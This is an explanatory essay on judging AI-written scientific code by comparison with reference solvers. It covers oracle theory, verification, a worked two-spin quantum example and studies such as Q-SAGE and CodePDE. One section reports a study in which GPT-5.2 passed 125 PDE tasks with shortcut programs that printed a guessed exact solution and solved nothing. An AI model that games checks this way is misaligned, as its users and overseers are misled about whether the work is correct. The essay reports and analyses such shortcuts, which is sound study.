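# Checking AI-written scientific code against a reference solver: what agreement shows and what it does not

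## What it means for scientific code to be correct

Scientific software calculates things about the natural or engineered world, such as how the climate will change, how much load a wing will bear, or how much energy a molecule holds. Most of it solves equations numerically because nobody can solve them with pen and paper. Roughly speaking, such a program is correct if the numbers it produces follow from its equations. This is hard to check because people usually write a scientific program to learn an answer they do not yet have, so there is often nothing to compare its output with.

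Language models now write programs of this kind, and one way to check them is to compare their output with that of software scientists already trust. The program the model wrote is the *candidate*, and the trusted program is the *reference solver*. Someone sets a *tolerance*, the largest difference between the two outputs that still counts as agreement, and the model revises the candidate until the difference is within it. Systems such as Q-SAGE run this loop automatically. Long before language models could write code, software testers and computational physicists developed the ideas needed to judge what this agreement shows.

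### Programs written to find the answer

Every test needs some way to decide whether the output is right, which software testers call an *oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it should answer no, and anyone who knows the calendar rule can confirm that. There is no comparable rule for checking a prediction of next century's rainfall. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge the output in such cases.

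*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It also defines how good an oracle is by comparing it with a perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict but which nobody has outside trivial cases. Let D be the oracle a tester has, and let *a* be one run of the program under test. D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything D accepts is right. D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that D accepts everything that is right.

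An oracle that consists of a reference solver and a tolerance can make two kinds of error. It is unsound if it ever passes a wrong candidate (a *false acceptance*) and incomplete if it ever fails a correct one (a *false rejection*). A false acceptance is usually worse, because a false rejection wastes time but prompts someone to check again.

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker (1982) introduced the term "non-testable" for programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". The term slightly overstates the problem, since anyone can run such a program and inspect its output, but they have no way to tell a correct output from one that is merely plausible.

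Scientific software includes many such programs, though it is hard to say how many. In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies and found that 30% of them reported oracle problems as an obstacle to testing. That is the share of papers that mention the problem, not the share of programs that have it, and the search for studies dates from January 2013. The reasons the studies gave still apply. Sometimes only an approximate answer exists, or the output is too complicated for anyone to predict. Some models have no single right answer for a given input, so an expert has to judge the result. Even testers who had an expected value struggled to decide how close to it a program's output should be.

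Faults in scientific code tend to change the output without crashing the program. Kanewala and Bieman collected cases of scientists who had to retract published work because of software faults, and of others who believed they needed a new physical model or algorithm until they found that small faults in the code had caused the problem. In one comparison, several programs for geoscientists produced essentially different results that all looked reasonable.

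### A second program as the check

In 1981 Weyuker and Martin Davis proposed checking a program's output against that of a second program, which they called a *pseudo-oracle*. As Barr and colleagues describe it, the second version must come from an independent source, such as another team of programmers or another programming language. The two versions, f₁ and f₂, pass the test on an input x if f₁(x) = f₂(x). The second program is only a "pseudo" oracle because it may be wrong too. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use a similar idea, *N-version programming*, in which several versions run side by side and a vote settles which output to use.

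A reference solver is a pseudo-oracle that somebody wrote earlier for other purposes. Using it saves the work of writing a second program for the comparison, and it usually has a record of past use that a new one would lack.

The method's current name, *differential testing*, comes from work on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman's group at the computer maker Digital generated random C programs and ran each one through several C compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, "a bug may have been exposed". Working out by hand what a random program should print is tedious, but running it through another compiler takes almost no effort, so the group could run millions of tests.

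McKeeman's software kept a test for inspection if the compilers' outputs differed, or if the compiler under test crashed or ran forever. If every compiler finished and they all agreed, it discarded the test as uninteresting. In the loop that checks AI-written code, by contrast, agreement ends the revision and lets the candidate through. A method can be very good at finding faults and still miss many, so its record of finding bugs does not settle how far to trust a pass.

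Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years comparing compilers using Csmith, their generator of random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reasoned that two deterministic programs that implement the same specification must give the same result on the same valid input, so if the results differ, at least one program is faulty. With three or more programs, a majority vote gives a good guess as to which. Much of the work went into ensuring that each test program had only one correct result. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs open, with 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith had to avoid or neutralise all of them.

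The premise does not hold for numerical work, and no generator can fix that. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, in a format called *floating point*, and two correct programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order will often disagree in the last digits. Yang and colleagues left floating-point numbers out of their generated programs. McKeeman kept them but printed only a few significant digits, a crude form of tolerance, because rounding differences did not interest him. Once a tester allows any tolerance, a small difference no longer proves a fault, and a pass no longer means that the two programs gave the same answer.

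Differential testing has since spread to database engines, Java virtual machines and deep-learning libraries. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) describes this spread and gives a small numerical example. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how strongly each frequency is present in a sequence of measurements. If a programmer types −1 instead of −2 for a coefficient in the formula, the program returns 2, 1, 0, 0 for the input 1, 0, 1, 0, when the correct transform is 2, 0, 2, 0. The faulty output doesn't look odd by itself, but comparing it with the output of a second implementation exposes the mistake on the first try.

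A pseudo-oracle is a second program used to check the first, and both may fail in the same way. Kanewala and Bieman list two other problems with using pseudo-oracles for scientific code. The second program may lack some special feature of the first, and when the two disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. They also found no empirical study of how well pseudo-oracles, or the other common remedies, detect subtle faults.

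Language models have since made oracles much easier to produce, but evidence on their quality is still thin. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies, across software of all kinds, in which a language model helped supply the oracle. Researchers most often judged such an oracle by its resemblance to a known one. Fewer deliberately put errors into a program (*seeded faults*) to see whether the oracle caught them. For comparisons between programs, Mughal and Bilal argue that the strength of the verdict depends on how independent the reference is. They rank a separately developed reference above a consensus among several programs from the same model. They present this ranking as conceptual, not measured, but it is hard to dispute.

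### From the world to the printed number

Software testers mostly ask whether a program does what its specification says. Computational physicists had to ask more than that, because a simulation can be wrong for reasons other than programming mistakes. Several steps separate the physical world from the computed result, and each introduces its own kind of error.

In the first step, someone decides which effects in nature matter and writes equations for them, leaving out the rest. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, call the result the *conceptual model*. It includes the main equations and the starting and boundary conditions. This step can introduce *modelling error*, where the equations describe something other than the real system.

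The modeller next discretizes the equations. Most equations of physics describe quantities that vary smoothly in space and time, but a computer can handle only finitely many numbers, so the modeller replaces the smooth quantities with values on a grid or at separate time steps. The difference between the exact solution and the solution on the grid is the *discretization error*. For example, the slope of x² at x = 1 is exactly 2, but estimating it from two points 0.1 apart gives (1.1² − 1²)/0.1 = 2.1. Halving the spacing gives 2.05. The error shrinks with the spacing, in this case in direct proportion to it. Even a program with no mistakes would print 2.1 for a spacing of 0.1.

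A person or a language model then turns the discretized equations into a program. This step can introduce *programming errors*, such as a wrong sign or a loop that stops one step early. The mistyped Fourier coefficient is an error of this kind.

Running the program adds two more errors. Many solvers improve their answer repeatedly and stop when the changes become small, which leaves an *iteration error*. Floating-point arithmetic also leaves a *round-off error* in nearly every operation. Standard double precision keeps about sixteen significant digits, so round-off is normally tiny, but it can affect results in unexpected places, as it probably did in Yu and Guo's faulty Fourier transform. Worked out by hand, their formula gives 1 as the real part of its last output, but they report 0. Rounding probably left the computed value slightly below 1, and their test code, which converts outputs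 to whole numbers by dropping the fraction, then turned it into 0.

*Verification* and *validation* divide these steps between them. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, so it covers everything from the equations to the printed number. Validation compares that number with experiment. Oberkampf and colleagues use "validation" only for measuring how closely computation and experiment agree, not for judging whether the agreement is good enough. They report that the US defense community includes that judgement in the word. The broader sense is more useful, because anyone about to act on a simulation needs both the measurement and the judgement.

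Verification has to come before comparison with experiment, because the errors from a bug and a poor model can cancel, and the program may then match the experiment closely. Kanewala and Bieman report that many scientists treat the code and the model as a single thing, and run the code to assess the model without checking separately for faults in the code. If the output then disagrees with experiment, they may revise the physics when the fault is in the code.

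Within verification, Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish *acknowledged* errors from *unacknowledged* ones. Discretization and round-off errors are acknowledged, since they are known to be present and there are methods for estimating their size. Programming errors are unacknowledged, and no straightforward method can estimate or bound their effect on the result. The tolerance in a comparison with a reference solver is chosen to allow for acknowledged errors, but it also allows any programming error whose effect is smaller than the tolerance.

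In 2003 Oberkampf and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever prove a computational physics code correct. Successful runs, however many, cannot show that a program is right in general, although one counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues compared verification to building a legal case, in which the evidence accumulates and others can inspect it. They did not want to define it as the absence of proof that the code is wrong, because a developer who never tested anything would meet that standard. Even when a proof exists, it covers only what somebody set out to prove. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but Yang and colleagues found bugs in its unproved parts that made it silently produce wrong code.

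Comparison with a reference solver is one piece of evidence that code is correct, and it belongs to verification. It covers only the final printed numbers, in which all the errors of both programs are already added together. An exact solution is the best thing to compare with. Oberkampf and colleagues also accept highly accurate numerical solutions as benchmarks, but consider exact ones the most reliable for difficult equations. Because exact solutions are scarce, people turn to reference solvers, and a problem that does have an exact solution is convenient for studying how the comparison behaves.

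### Two spins in a transverse field

One such problem comes from quantum physics and takes half a page. A *spin* is about the simplest quantum object there is: measure it along a chosen axis and the result is either up (↑) or down (↓). Two operators, which are rules for turning one state into another, are enough to describe it here. Z leaves an up state alone and multiplies a down state by −1. X flips up to down and down to up. For two spins, labelled 1 and 2, the energy operator is

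H = −J Z₁Z₂ − h(X₁ + X₂)

where J is the strength of the coupling between the spins and h the strength of a magnetic field at right angles to the up–down axis (hence "transverse"). Both are positive. Z₁Z₂ equals +1 when the spins point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways, so the first term favours aligned spins. The second term flips the spins one at a time and works against any fixed arrangement.

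The energies the pair can have are the *eigenvalues* of H, the numbers E for which some state ψ satisfies Hψ = Eψ. With the four arrangements in the order ↑↑, ↑↓, ↓↑, ↓↓, H is this table of numbers:

| | ↑↑ | ↑↓ | ↓↑ | ↓↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ↑↑ | −J | −h | −h | 0 |
| ↑↓ | −h | J | 0 | −h |
| ↓↑ | −h | 0 | J | −h |
| ↓↓ | 0 | −h | −h | −J |

A computer would find the eigenvalues directly. By hand it is easier to use the symmetry between the arrangements. Let a = (↑↑ + ↓↓)/√2 and b = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2. Applying H to each gives

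Ha = −J a − 2h b

Hb = −2h a + J b

so any energy built from a and b must satisfy (−J − E)(J − E) − 4h² = 0, which simplifies to E² = J² + 4h². The other two states are the differences (↑↑ − ↓↓)/√2 and (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2. In these the effects of the field cancel, leaving energies of −J and +J. The lowest energy of the pair is therefore

E₀ = −√(J² + 4h²)

and the next level is −J. For J = 1 and h = 0.5, E₀ = −√2 ≈ −1.4142 and the next level is −1. The remaining two levels are 1 and 1.4142.

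Most of the errors described above are absent or negligible here. Only experiment can show whether any real pair of atoms obeys this H. These energies have no discretization error because there is no grid, although a program that followed the spins through time in finite steps would introduce some. Round-off affects roughly the sixteenth digit. The remaining source of error is the programming. A candidate that left out the field on the second spin would instead solve H = −J Z₁Z₂ − h X₁, whose lowest energy is −√(J² + h²), or −1.1180 for the same J and h. That is off by about 0.3, which any sensible tolerance would catch.

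## The loop step by step, and what it has achieved

To check a two-spin program by hand, a physicist would run it, compare the energy it prints with −1.4142, and revise the code if the two differ. Q-SAGE (Quantum-Solver Automated GEneration) automates this loop. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, used it to measure how often language models write correct programs for quantum computers. They ran everything on an ordinary 48-processor machine, so the quantum programs ran in simulation. Little in the loop is specific to quantum computing, and other groups have built similar loops for fluid flow, heat and cosmology.

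### One trip round the loop

A user of Q-SAGE supplies a machine-readable description of the problem (its name, parameters and their values), a first prompt, a feedback prompt for later turns, and a classical solver. The classical solver, a conventional program for ordinary computers, acts as the reference solver. The user also sets a tolerance τ, a time limit and a maximum number of turns.

1. The *prompter* sends the first prompt to the model and receives a program, the candidate.
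2. The *runner* executes the candidate in a controlled environment and records whatever it prints, including error messages. It stops the candidate if the time limit runs out. A second runner executes the classical solver on the same problem.
3. Once both have finished, the *verifier* receives the two results and returns a pass or a fail. For a single energy, the candidate passes if |E(candidate) − E(reference)| ≤ τ. A pass ends the loop.
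4. After a fail, the prompter sends the model the outcome and asks it to fix the code. The new program goes back to step 2.
5. If ten programs in a row fail, the run ends without a solution.

The first prompt gives the equations, the boundary conditions and the exact versions of the software libraries. It also requires the program to print only numbers so that the verifier can read them. For harder problems, it may outline the calculation or set it out step by step. The model therefore implements a calculation that somebody else has already chosen, at least in broad terms.

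The feedback prompt can be short because the model receives the whole conversation each time. Baresi and colleagues tried two versions. The standard version contains only the last program's output, which may be an error message or a wrong number. The *informed* version adds the classical solver's number.

The two-spin example shows what this looks like in practice, since it is the smallest case of the transverse-field Ising model, one of the problems in the study. The prompt for that problem asks for a *variational quantum eigensolver* (VQE). This method prepares a trial state with adjustable settings, estimates its energy, and changes the settings to bring the energy down. No state has an energy below E₀, so a correct program approaches E₀ from above. Suppose J = 1, h = 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.001. An invented run might go like this:

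| Turn | Fault in the candidate | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports a function that the library does not have | Error message | Fail |
| 2 | Leaves out the field on the second spin | −1.1180 | Fail |
| 3 | Tries only states in which the two spins are independent | −1.2500 | Fail |
| 4 | None | −1.4142 | Pass |

The third candidate has the right H and finds the lowest energy its trial states allow, but those states are too simple. If the two spins are independent and each leans towards the field by an angle θ, their energy is −J cos²θ − 2h sin θ. The minimum is at sin θ = h/J, where the energy is −J − h²/J, or −1.25. Reaching −1.4142 takes an *entangled* state, which can't be described by giving the state of each spin separately. After turn 3, standard feedback would report only that −1.25 is wrong, while informed feedback would also report that it is 0.16 too high.

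### Five models on five families of problems

Baresi and colleagues tested five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. They gave each model five families of problems, with four instances per family that differed in their parameter values. They ran every combination ten times with both versions of the feedback prompt, for a total of 2,000 runs of up to ten turns each. The table gives the share of runs that had produced a passing program by the first, fifth and tenth turn, averaged over all models and both prompts.

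| Family | What the program has to find | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transverse-field Ising | Lowest energy of a set of spins in a field | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| MaxCut | Division of a network into two groups with the most links between them | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Hydrogen molecule | Lowest energy at a given distance between the atoms | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model | Evolution in time of a simplified theory of charged particles | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
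| Fermi-Hubbard | Lowest energy of electrons that hop between sites and repel each other | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Retries helped a lot on the first two families, mostly within five turns, though each retry also gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Baresi and colleagues attribute the differences between families to the structure of the problems. The Ising model and MaxCut translate almost directly into operations on quantum bits. Electrons obey different rules from spins, so a program for an electron problem has to convert one description into the other without getting a sign wrong.

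GPT-5.2 was further ahead of the other four models than these averages suggest. On the hydrogen molecule it had 43 failed turns in 80 runs. A run that never succeeds has ten failed turns, so at most four of the 80 can have ended without a solution. The other four models together must then have solved about one run in eight. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 solved at least 95% of its runs on the Ising model and MaxCut. It did badly on the other two families, with 670 failed turns out of a possible 800 on the Schwinger model and 762 on Fermi-Hubbard.

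All of this concerns small problems. The computation the classical solvers need grows exponentially with the size of the system, so Baresi and colleagues kept to sizes the solvers could handle within the time limit. People want quantum computers for larger systems, where the loop has no reference to check against.

### From crashes to wrong numbers

A failed turn can end in a crash, a timeout or a wrong number. Baresi and colleagues sorted the failures using rules based on telltale error messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly failed before its code could run. On the hydrogen molecule, 91.6% of its failures were code-generation errors, largely because it kept adding explanations where the prompt allowed only code. Incorrect calls to library functions accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-120b's failures on the Ising model. GPT-5.2 usually wrote code that ran, and 90.7% of its failures on the hydrogen molecule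 were wrong numbers.

Baresi and colleagues conclude from this that errors shift from syntax to numerical accuracy as models improve, which is true only of each error type's share of failures. GPT-5.2's 90.7% amounts to 39 wrong numbers, while the larger Qwen3-Coder produced about 620 on the same family. The stronger model made fewer mistakes of every kind, and crashes declined fastest. Fermi-Hubbard doesn't fit the pattern even by share, since only one of GPT-5.2's failures there was a wrong number. Three quarters were timeouts, even though the time limit was 3,000 seconds, compared with 300 for the other families.

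The shift still matters to anyone who relies on the loop because a wrong number, unlike a crash, is obvious only to someone who knows the right one. As models improve, the loop therefore depends more on its reference solver to detect errors.

Retries also take time. In every family, the time to the first passing program was significantly longer than the first turn, as expected, since it includes that turn. But some runs took orders of magnitude longer than a single attempt, especially on Fermi-Hubbard and the Schwinger model. For GPT-5.2, the extra time was not statistically significant, because the model tended to succeed within a few turns.

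### Can the loop do without its oracle?

Baresi and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between models given the expected value in the feedback prompt and models not given it. They take this to mean that where no classical reference exists, developers may still get correct programs in a few turns "without relying on an oracle".

The experiment does not show that the loop works without a reference solver, because both versions relied on one. The classical solver ran every time, the verifier compared its result with the candidate's, and the model got another turn only if the two disagreed. Even feedback that omitted the correct value, −1.4142, would indicate that −1.25 was wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether a model needs the right answer to fix its code. A developer with no reference would first need a way to tell whether the code needs fixing.

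In the invented two-spin run, such a developer would probably have stopped at turn 2, because the program ran and −1.1180 is a reasonable energy for a pair of spins. The success rates also depend on the oracle. A success rate of 88% after ten turns means that in 88% of runs, one of up to ten programs agreed with the reference. Without the reference, the developer would not know which program to keep.

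Without a reference, retries would keep some of their benefit, because Python would still report errors such as a missing function. Only 3.6% of gpt-oss-120b's failures on the Ising model were wrong numbers. But wrong numbers made up 87.2% of the larger Qwen3-Coder's failures on the hydrogen molecule, and each of them could have passed for a success if there were no reference to check against.

The statistical test may also have been too weak to detect a modest benefit from seeing the expected value. The p-values that Baresi and colleagues report for the effect of extra turns match a test that compares two sets of four success rates, with one rate per instance in each set. If they compared the two prompts in the same way, the difference could be significant only when practically all four rates under one prompt were above all four under the other. The same weakness applies to the Fermi-Hubbard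 and Schwinger problems, where they report that retries made no significant difference. On Fermi-Hubbard, GPT-5.2's improvement with informed feedback had a large effect size but a p-value of 0.07.

A fair test would keep the reference out of the loop and use it only for scoring afterwards. Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *GPUPhysBench*, did almost exactly this with 50 simulation tasks involving fluids, deformable solids and granular materials. Each model had 30 or 60 minutes to write, run and improve its code on a graphics processor. It could inspect its own output, but it did not see the reference output and was not told whether its results were correct. Sun and colleagues then compared the finished programs with reference programs, including on inputs the models had never seen. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol passed all 50 tasks.

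This result is much better support for the suggestion that developers can manage without an oracle in the loop. But the prompts specified the equations, the discretization and the boundary conditions, so the models only had to implement a given method faithfully. Establishing the result also required the reference programs. Qwen-3.8-Max passed 52% of the same tasks, and a developer using it without a reference would have had little idea which programs to trust.

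### What other systems compare with

Most systems related to Q-SAGE deal with differential equations, which describe how quantities change in space or time. In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on five families of partial differential equations (PDEs), including the equations for compressible flow. Their system has two loops. In the first, the model gets up to four rounds to fix a program that crashes, using the error messages. In the second, the system measures how far the program's solution is from a reference solution, and the model uses that measurement to improve the code.

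CodePDE's best-known result is that self-debugging raised the share of "bug-free" solvers from 41% to 84%, where "bug-free" means only that the program ran to the end. The first loop has no way to check whether the answer is correct, so a program with the wrong sign in its equation would count as bug-free.

The second loop does use a reference, but it has no tolerance and never declares a program correct. Li and colleagues took the five most accurate programs for each problem, had the model write 12 revised ones, and kept the one with the smallest error. For *s* = 1, …, S test cases with reference solution u and computed solution û, the error is

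nRMSE = (1/S) Σₛ ‖u⁽ˢ⁾ − û⁽ˢ⁾‖ / ‖u⁽ˢ⁾‖

or roughly the size of the discrepancy as a fraction of the size of the solution. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, the best program had an error of 0.00011, against 0.00036 for a solver that the researchers wrote by hand. On the reaction-diffusion problem every model did worse than the handwritten solver, which used an exact formula for the reaction part where the models' programs typically approximated it.

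On four of the five families, the best AI-written program had a smaller error than the handwritten one. One of the four is advection, in which a pattern drifts along. The handwritten solver for advection uses the exact solution, so no program should have a smaller error. Yet its error was 0.00103, while programs from at least eight models had an error of 0.00097. The most likely explanation is that the reference data contain an error of about a tenth of a percent. Below that level, a smaller measured error no longer means a more accurate program.

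*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) reports errors about six orders of magnitude smaller than CodePDE's on the same five families, including 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for advection. If the exact solution differs from CodePDE's reference data by 10⁻³, no program can be that close to both. Du and colleagues must have measured the advection error against something other than that data, presumably the exact solution, so their figure and CodePDE's are not directly comparable.

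AutoNumerics has no reference solver. GPT-4.1 proposes ten numerical methods for a problem and writes programs for the best five. It fixes crashes on a coarse grid, where runs take little compute, before moving to a fine one. If the equation has a known exact solution, the system compares the program's output with it. If not, the system substitutes the output into the equation and measures how closely the two sides match. On 11 of the 19 test problems with an explicit exact solution, the relative error was about one in a million or less. The worst result was a relative error of 0.98 on a five-dimensional problem, which is hardly better than returning zero everywhere.

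*SciML Agents* (2025) takes on an easier task and has no loop. It introduced 1,000 word problems about ordinary differential equations, such as how fast a capacitor discharges. For each problem, the model writes a program that calls a standard library to solve the equation. The reference is the exact formula, derived by the algebra software SymPy, and a program passes if its relative error is below 1%. Before training, 27% of the programs written by a very small Qwen3 model ran, and 63% of those were correct. After training on 900 of the problems, 97% ran and 88% of those were correct, so the share of all programs that were correct rose from about 17% to 85%. Larger reasoning models did nearly perfectly with careful prompting alone.

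*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a single program, a *Boltzmann solver*, which predicts the statistical pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Cosmologists already have two trusted programs for this, CLASS and CAMB. The new one had to do the same job and also give the derivatives of its results, which make it much faster to fit models to data. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, knew the field only in outline and could not have written the program in a reasonable time.

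CLASS was the reference solver, and Claude had instructions to write tests against it and run them continually. Claude could also compare intermediate results with CLASS's to find where in the calculation a discrepancy began, whereas Q-SAGE's feedback covers only the final output. The target was agreement within 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree. Claude reached agreement within 1% across the outputs. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's post *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), the agent did not run continuously and needed several restarts.

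For a while, Claude tested the program at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it missed bugs that appeared at others. Mishra-Sharma does not consider the result ready for production, because in some regimes it does not match CLASS closely enough. The post also recommends using a script to keep an agent working. Whenever the agent stops, the script prompts it to check whether it has really finished, until it replies "DONE" or reaches a set number of rounds. This method relies on the model to judge when to stop, while Q-SAGE relies on the verifier.

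The comparison has also become part of ordinary software tools. *FOMTools* (2026) describes a package in which an agent writes fast code for optimisation algorithms. After each phase, the package runs the new code on sampled parameters and compares its final state with that of a slower reference version.

### Newer models, and passes that solved nothing

The models in the Q-SAGE study came out between August 2025 and February 2026, and several generations have followed. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) links the older results to newer ones by starting with GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the Q-SAGE study. GPT-5.2 attempted 290 PDE tasks five times each, and 1,162 of the 1,450 programs (80%) passed. Linghu and Wang then traced how each passing program had produced its output and found that in 125 cases the output was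 not a numerical solution.

These programs took advantage of how the tasks were made. To get a problem with a known answer, a benchmark designer can choose the answer first and then work out which equation it satisfies. For example, u = sin(πx) satisfies −u″ = π² sin(πx). A model that sees the right-hand side can guess u and write a program that just evaluates sin(πx). The output matches the reference to the last digit, but the program would be useless on any equation whose solution the model could not guess. When Linghu and Wang told the model not to do this, it passed 107 of the same 125 runs by solving the equation properly.

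Later models did better on some tasks, with no shortcuts. GPT-5.6-sol passed 126 of 128 runs with the exact solution withheld. Both failures were false rejections on one task whose statement had a sign error. The programs solved the equation as written and so got the negative of the reference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 128 of their runs on problems that have no exact formula. But GPT-5.5 passed only 237 of 384 runs on another set of tasks, built to cover every combination of six design features, so no one of these figures should be taken as a general success rate. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines finite element code and whether models can write both the programs and the tests.

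*RSI-PDEbench* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the Q-SAGE loop with current models, on a harder task. The model receives 256 measurements of a solution and a list of possible equations, and must identify the equation that produced the data and then solve it. During development, it submits programs up to 30 times for each of three groups of problems, and receives the error of their solutions against the reference. Lu and colleagues then freeze the code and run it on new cases, where it has to come within 0.2% of the reference on most problems. In three runs, Claude Opus 5.5, working in a standard coding tool, passed between 187 and 198 of the 210 new cases with noise-free data. Lu and colleagues also designed their own version of the loop. Averaged over four models, its pass rate on the noise-free cases was nearly three times that of programs written in a single run.

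That study bases its final score entirely on held-out inputs, which are problems that were not used to revise the code. Q-SAGE instead used the same comparison to end a run and to count it as a success.

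## How a reference solver earns trust

A test on held-out inputs still treats the reference solver's output as the right answer. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation* (2003), examined that assumption for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their argument starts from an inequality. If c is the candidate's output, r the reference's output and t the exact solution of the equations, then

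|c − t| ≤ |c − r| + |r − t|

The candidate's error is at most the gap between the two programs' results plus the reference's own error. The loop measures only the gap, which the tolerance keeps small, so a pass limits the candidate's error only if someone already knows how accurate the reference is.

In the two-spin example with J = 1 and h = 0.5, the exact energy is −1.4142. Suppose the reference is a program that treats the two spins as independent and returns −1.2500. The candidate makes the same simplification, stops its search slightly early and returns −1.2496. The two results differ by 0.0004, which is within a tolerance of 0.001. The candidate's real error is 0.1646, about 400 times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the simplification both programs make.

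A correct candidate would print −1.4142 and fail. The loop would then send correct code back to the model to be fixed, and informed feedback would give −1.2500 as the target. The model could pass by restricting its program to independent spins. A wrong reference can do more harm in a loop than in a single test, because each revision pushes the candidate towards the wrong answer.

Reversing the inequality shows that a candidate that passes with tolerance τ has an error of at least |r − t| − τ. A program that closely matches an inaccurate reference must therefore be about as inaccurate itself, as probably happened with CodePDE's advection data.

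### Why not test the candidate directly?

Trucano and colleagues argue that a reference solver needs documented verification of its own. But once the tests for that verification exist, a developer could also run them on the candidate code and measure its error directly. Comparing the two programs is then often just a way to save labour. Trucano and colleagues accept that comparison can help with verification, but they want better tests to come first, and they call using comparison for validation "improper and dangerous".

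Long use is no substitute for this documentation, which can be thin. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) reviewed the documentation for commercial engineering software. ANSYS and ABAQUS, used mainly for the mechanics of solids, had roughly 270 formal verification tests. Oberkampf and Trucano admired the documentation but objected that the tests mostly demonstrated "engineering accuracy" and did not carefully measure the numerical error. They found no extensive, formally documented test sets for the commercial fluid-flow programs they examined, and they cited a study in which three such programs did poorly on relatively simple problems. The software may have improved in the almost twenty years since, but the objection still applies to any reference, because showing that a program is accurate enough for engineering does not establish the size of |r − t|.

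The obvious reply to Trucano and colleagues is that hard problems have no exact solution to test against, so a second program may be the only check available. For instance, no formula gives the full statistical pattern of the Big Bang's afterglow, which is why Mishra-Sharma had Claude compare its program with CLASS. Running the reference's tests on the candidate can also be impractical, because a model often writes a program for just one problem. A program that handles only two spins, for example, cannot run a test with twenty.

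On those hard problems, though, the size of the reference's error is usually unclear, so a pass puts no firm limit on the candidate's error. A failure is more informative. If the two outputs differ by d, then d ≤ |c − t| + |r − t|, so at least one of the programs must be off by d/2 or more, however hard the problem is and however little anyone knows about either program. So the reply is right that a second program is valuable on hard problems, but mainly for finding faults, and much less for ruling them out. Where the candidate can run a case with an exact solution, it makes sense to do that first and compare programs afterwards.

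### Exact references for small quantum systems

Small quantum systems largely avoid this dilemma because *exact diagonalization* can solve problems that have no formula and also limit its error. A set of n spins has 2ⁿ arrangements, so its energy operator H is a table with 2ⁿ rows and columns. Exact diagonalization builds the whole table and computes its eigenvalues with standard linear-algebra routines. It needs no grid and no guess about the lowest-energy state.

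The result is also easy to check. Suppose the solver returns an energy E and a state ψ of length 1. Substituting them back into the equation gives the *residual* ε = ‖Hψ − Eψ‖, which is zero for an exact answer. A theorem of linear algebra guarantees that, for any symmetric table, a true eigenvalue lies within ε of E. The user can therefore put an upper limit on the solver's numerical error without knowing the exact answer. The method is limited by the size of the table, which has about a million rows for 20 spins and about a trillion for 40.

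Chemists use a similar method for molecules, called *full configuration interaction*. They choose a *basis set*, a finite set of functions that describe where the electrons can be. The program considers every way of distributing the electrons among these functions and diagonalizes the resulting matrix. The answer is exact for the chosen basis set but not for the molecule. Near the usual bond length of the hydrogen molecule, the smallest common basis set gives an energy of about −1.137 hartree (the atomic unit of energy), while the exact value is about −1.174. The difference is more than twenty times the 0.0016 hartree defined as chemical accuracy. A candidate program that used a better basis set than the reference would therefore fail the comparison even though its energy was closer to the exact value.

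Even a perfectly solved table may describe a different problem from the candidate's. Physicists write the two-spin system in several ways, and each gives a different number for J = 1 and h = 0.5:

| What the reference computes | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest energy of H as defined here | −1.4142 |
| The same, with spin operators that take the values ±½ instead of ±1 | −0.5590 |
| The same as the first, but for a closed ring, which counts the single link twice | −2.2361 |
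| Lowest energy per spin | −0.7071 |

All four numbers are right for what the program computes, but the loop would count any mismatch as the candidate's error. Similar mismatches can occur with molecules. Some programs take distances in ångströms and others in bohrs, which are about half as long. Some leave out the repulsion between the nuclei, which changes the hydrogen molecule's energy from −1.137 to about −1.857.

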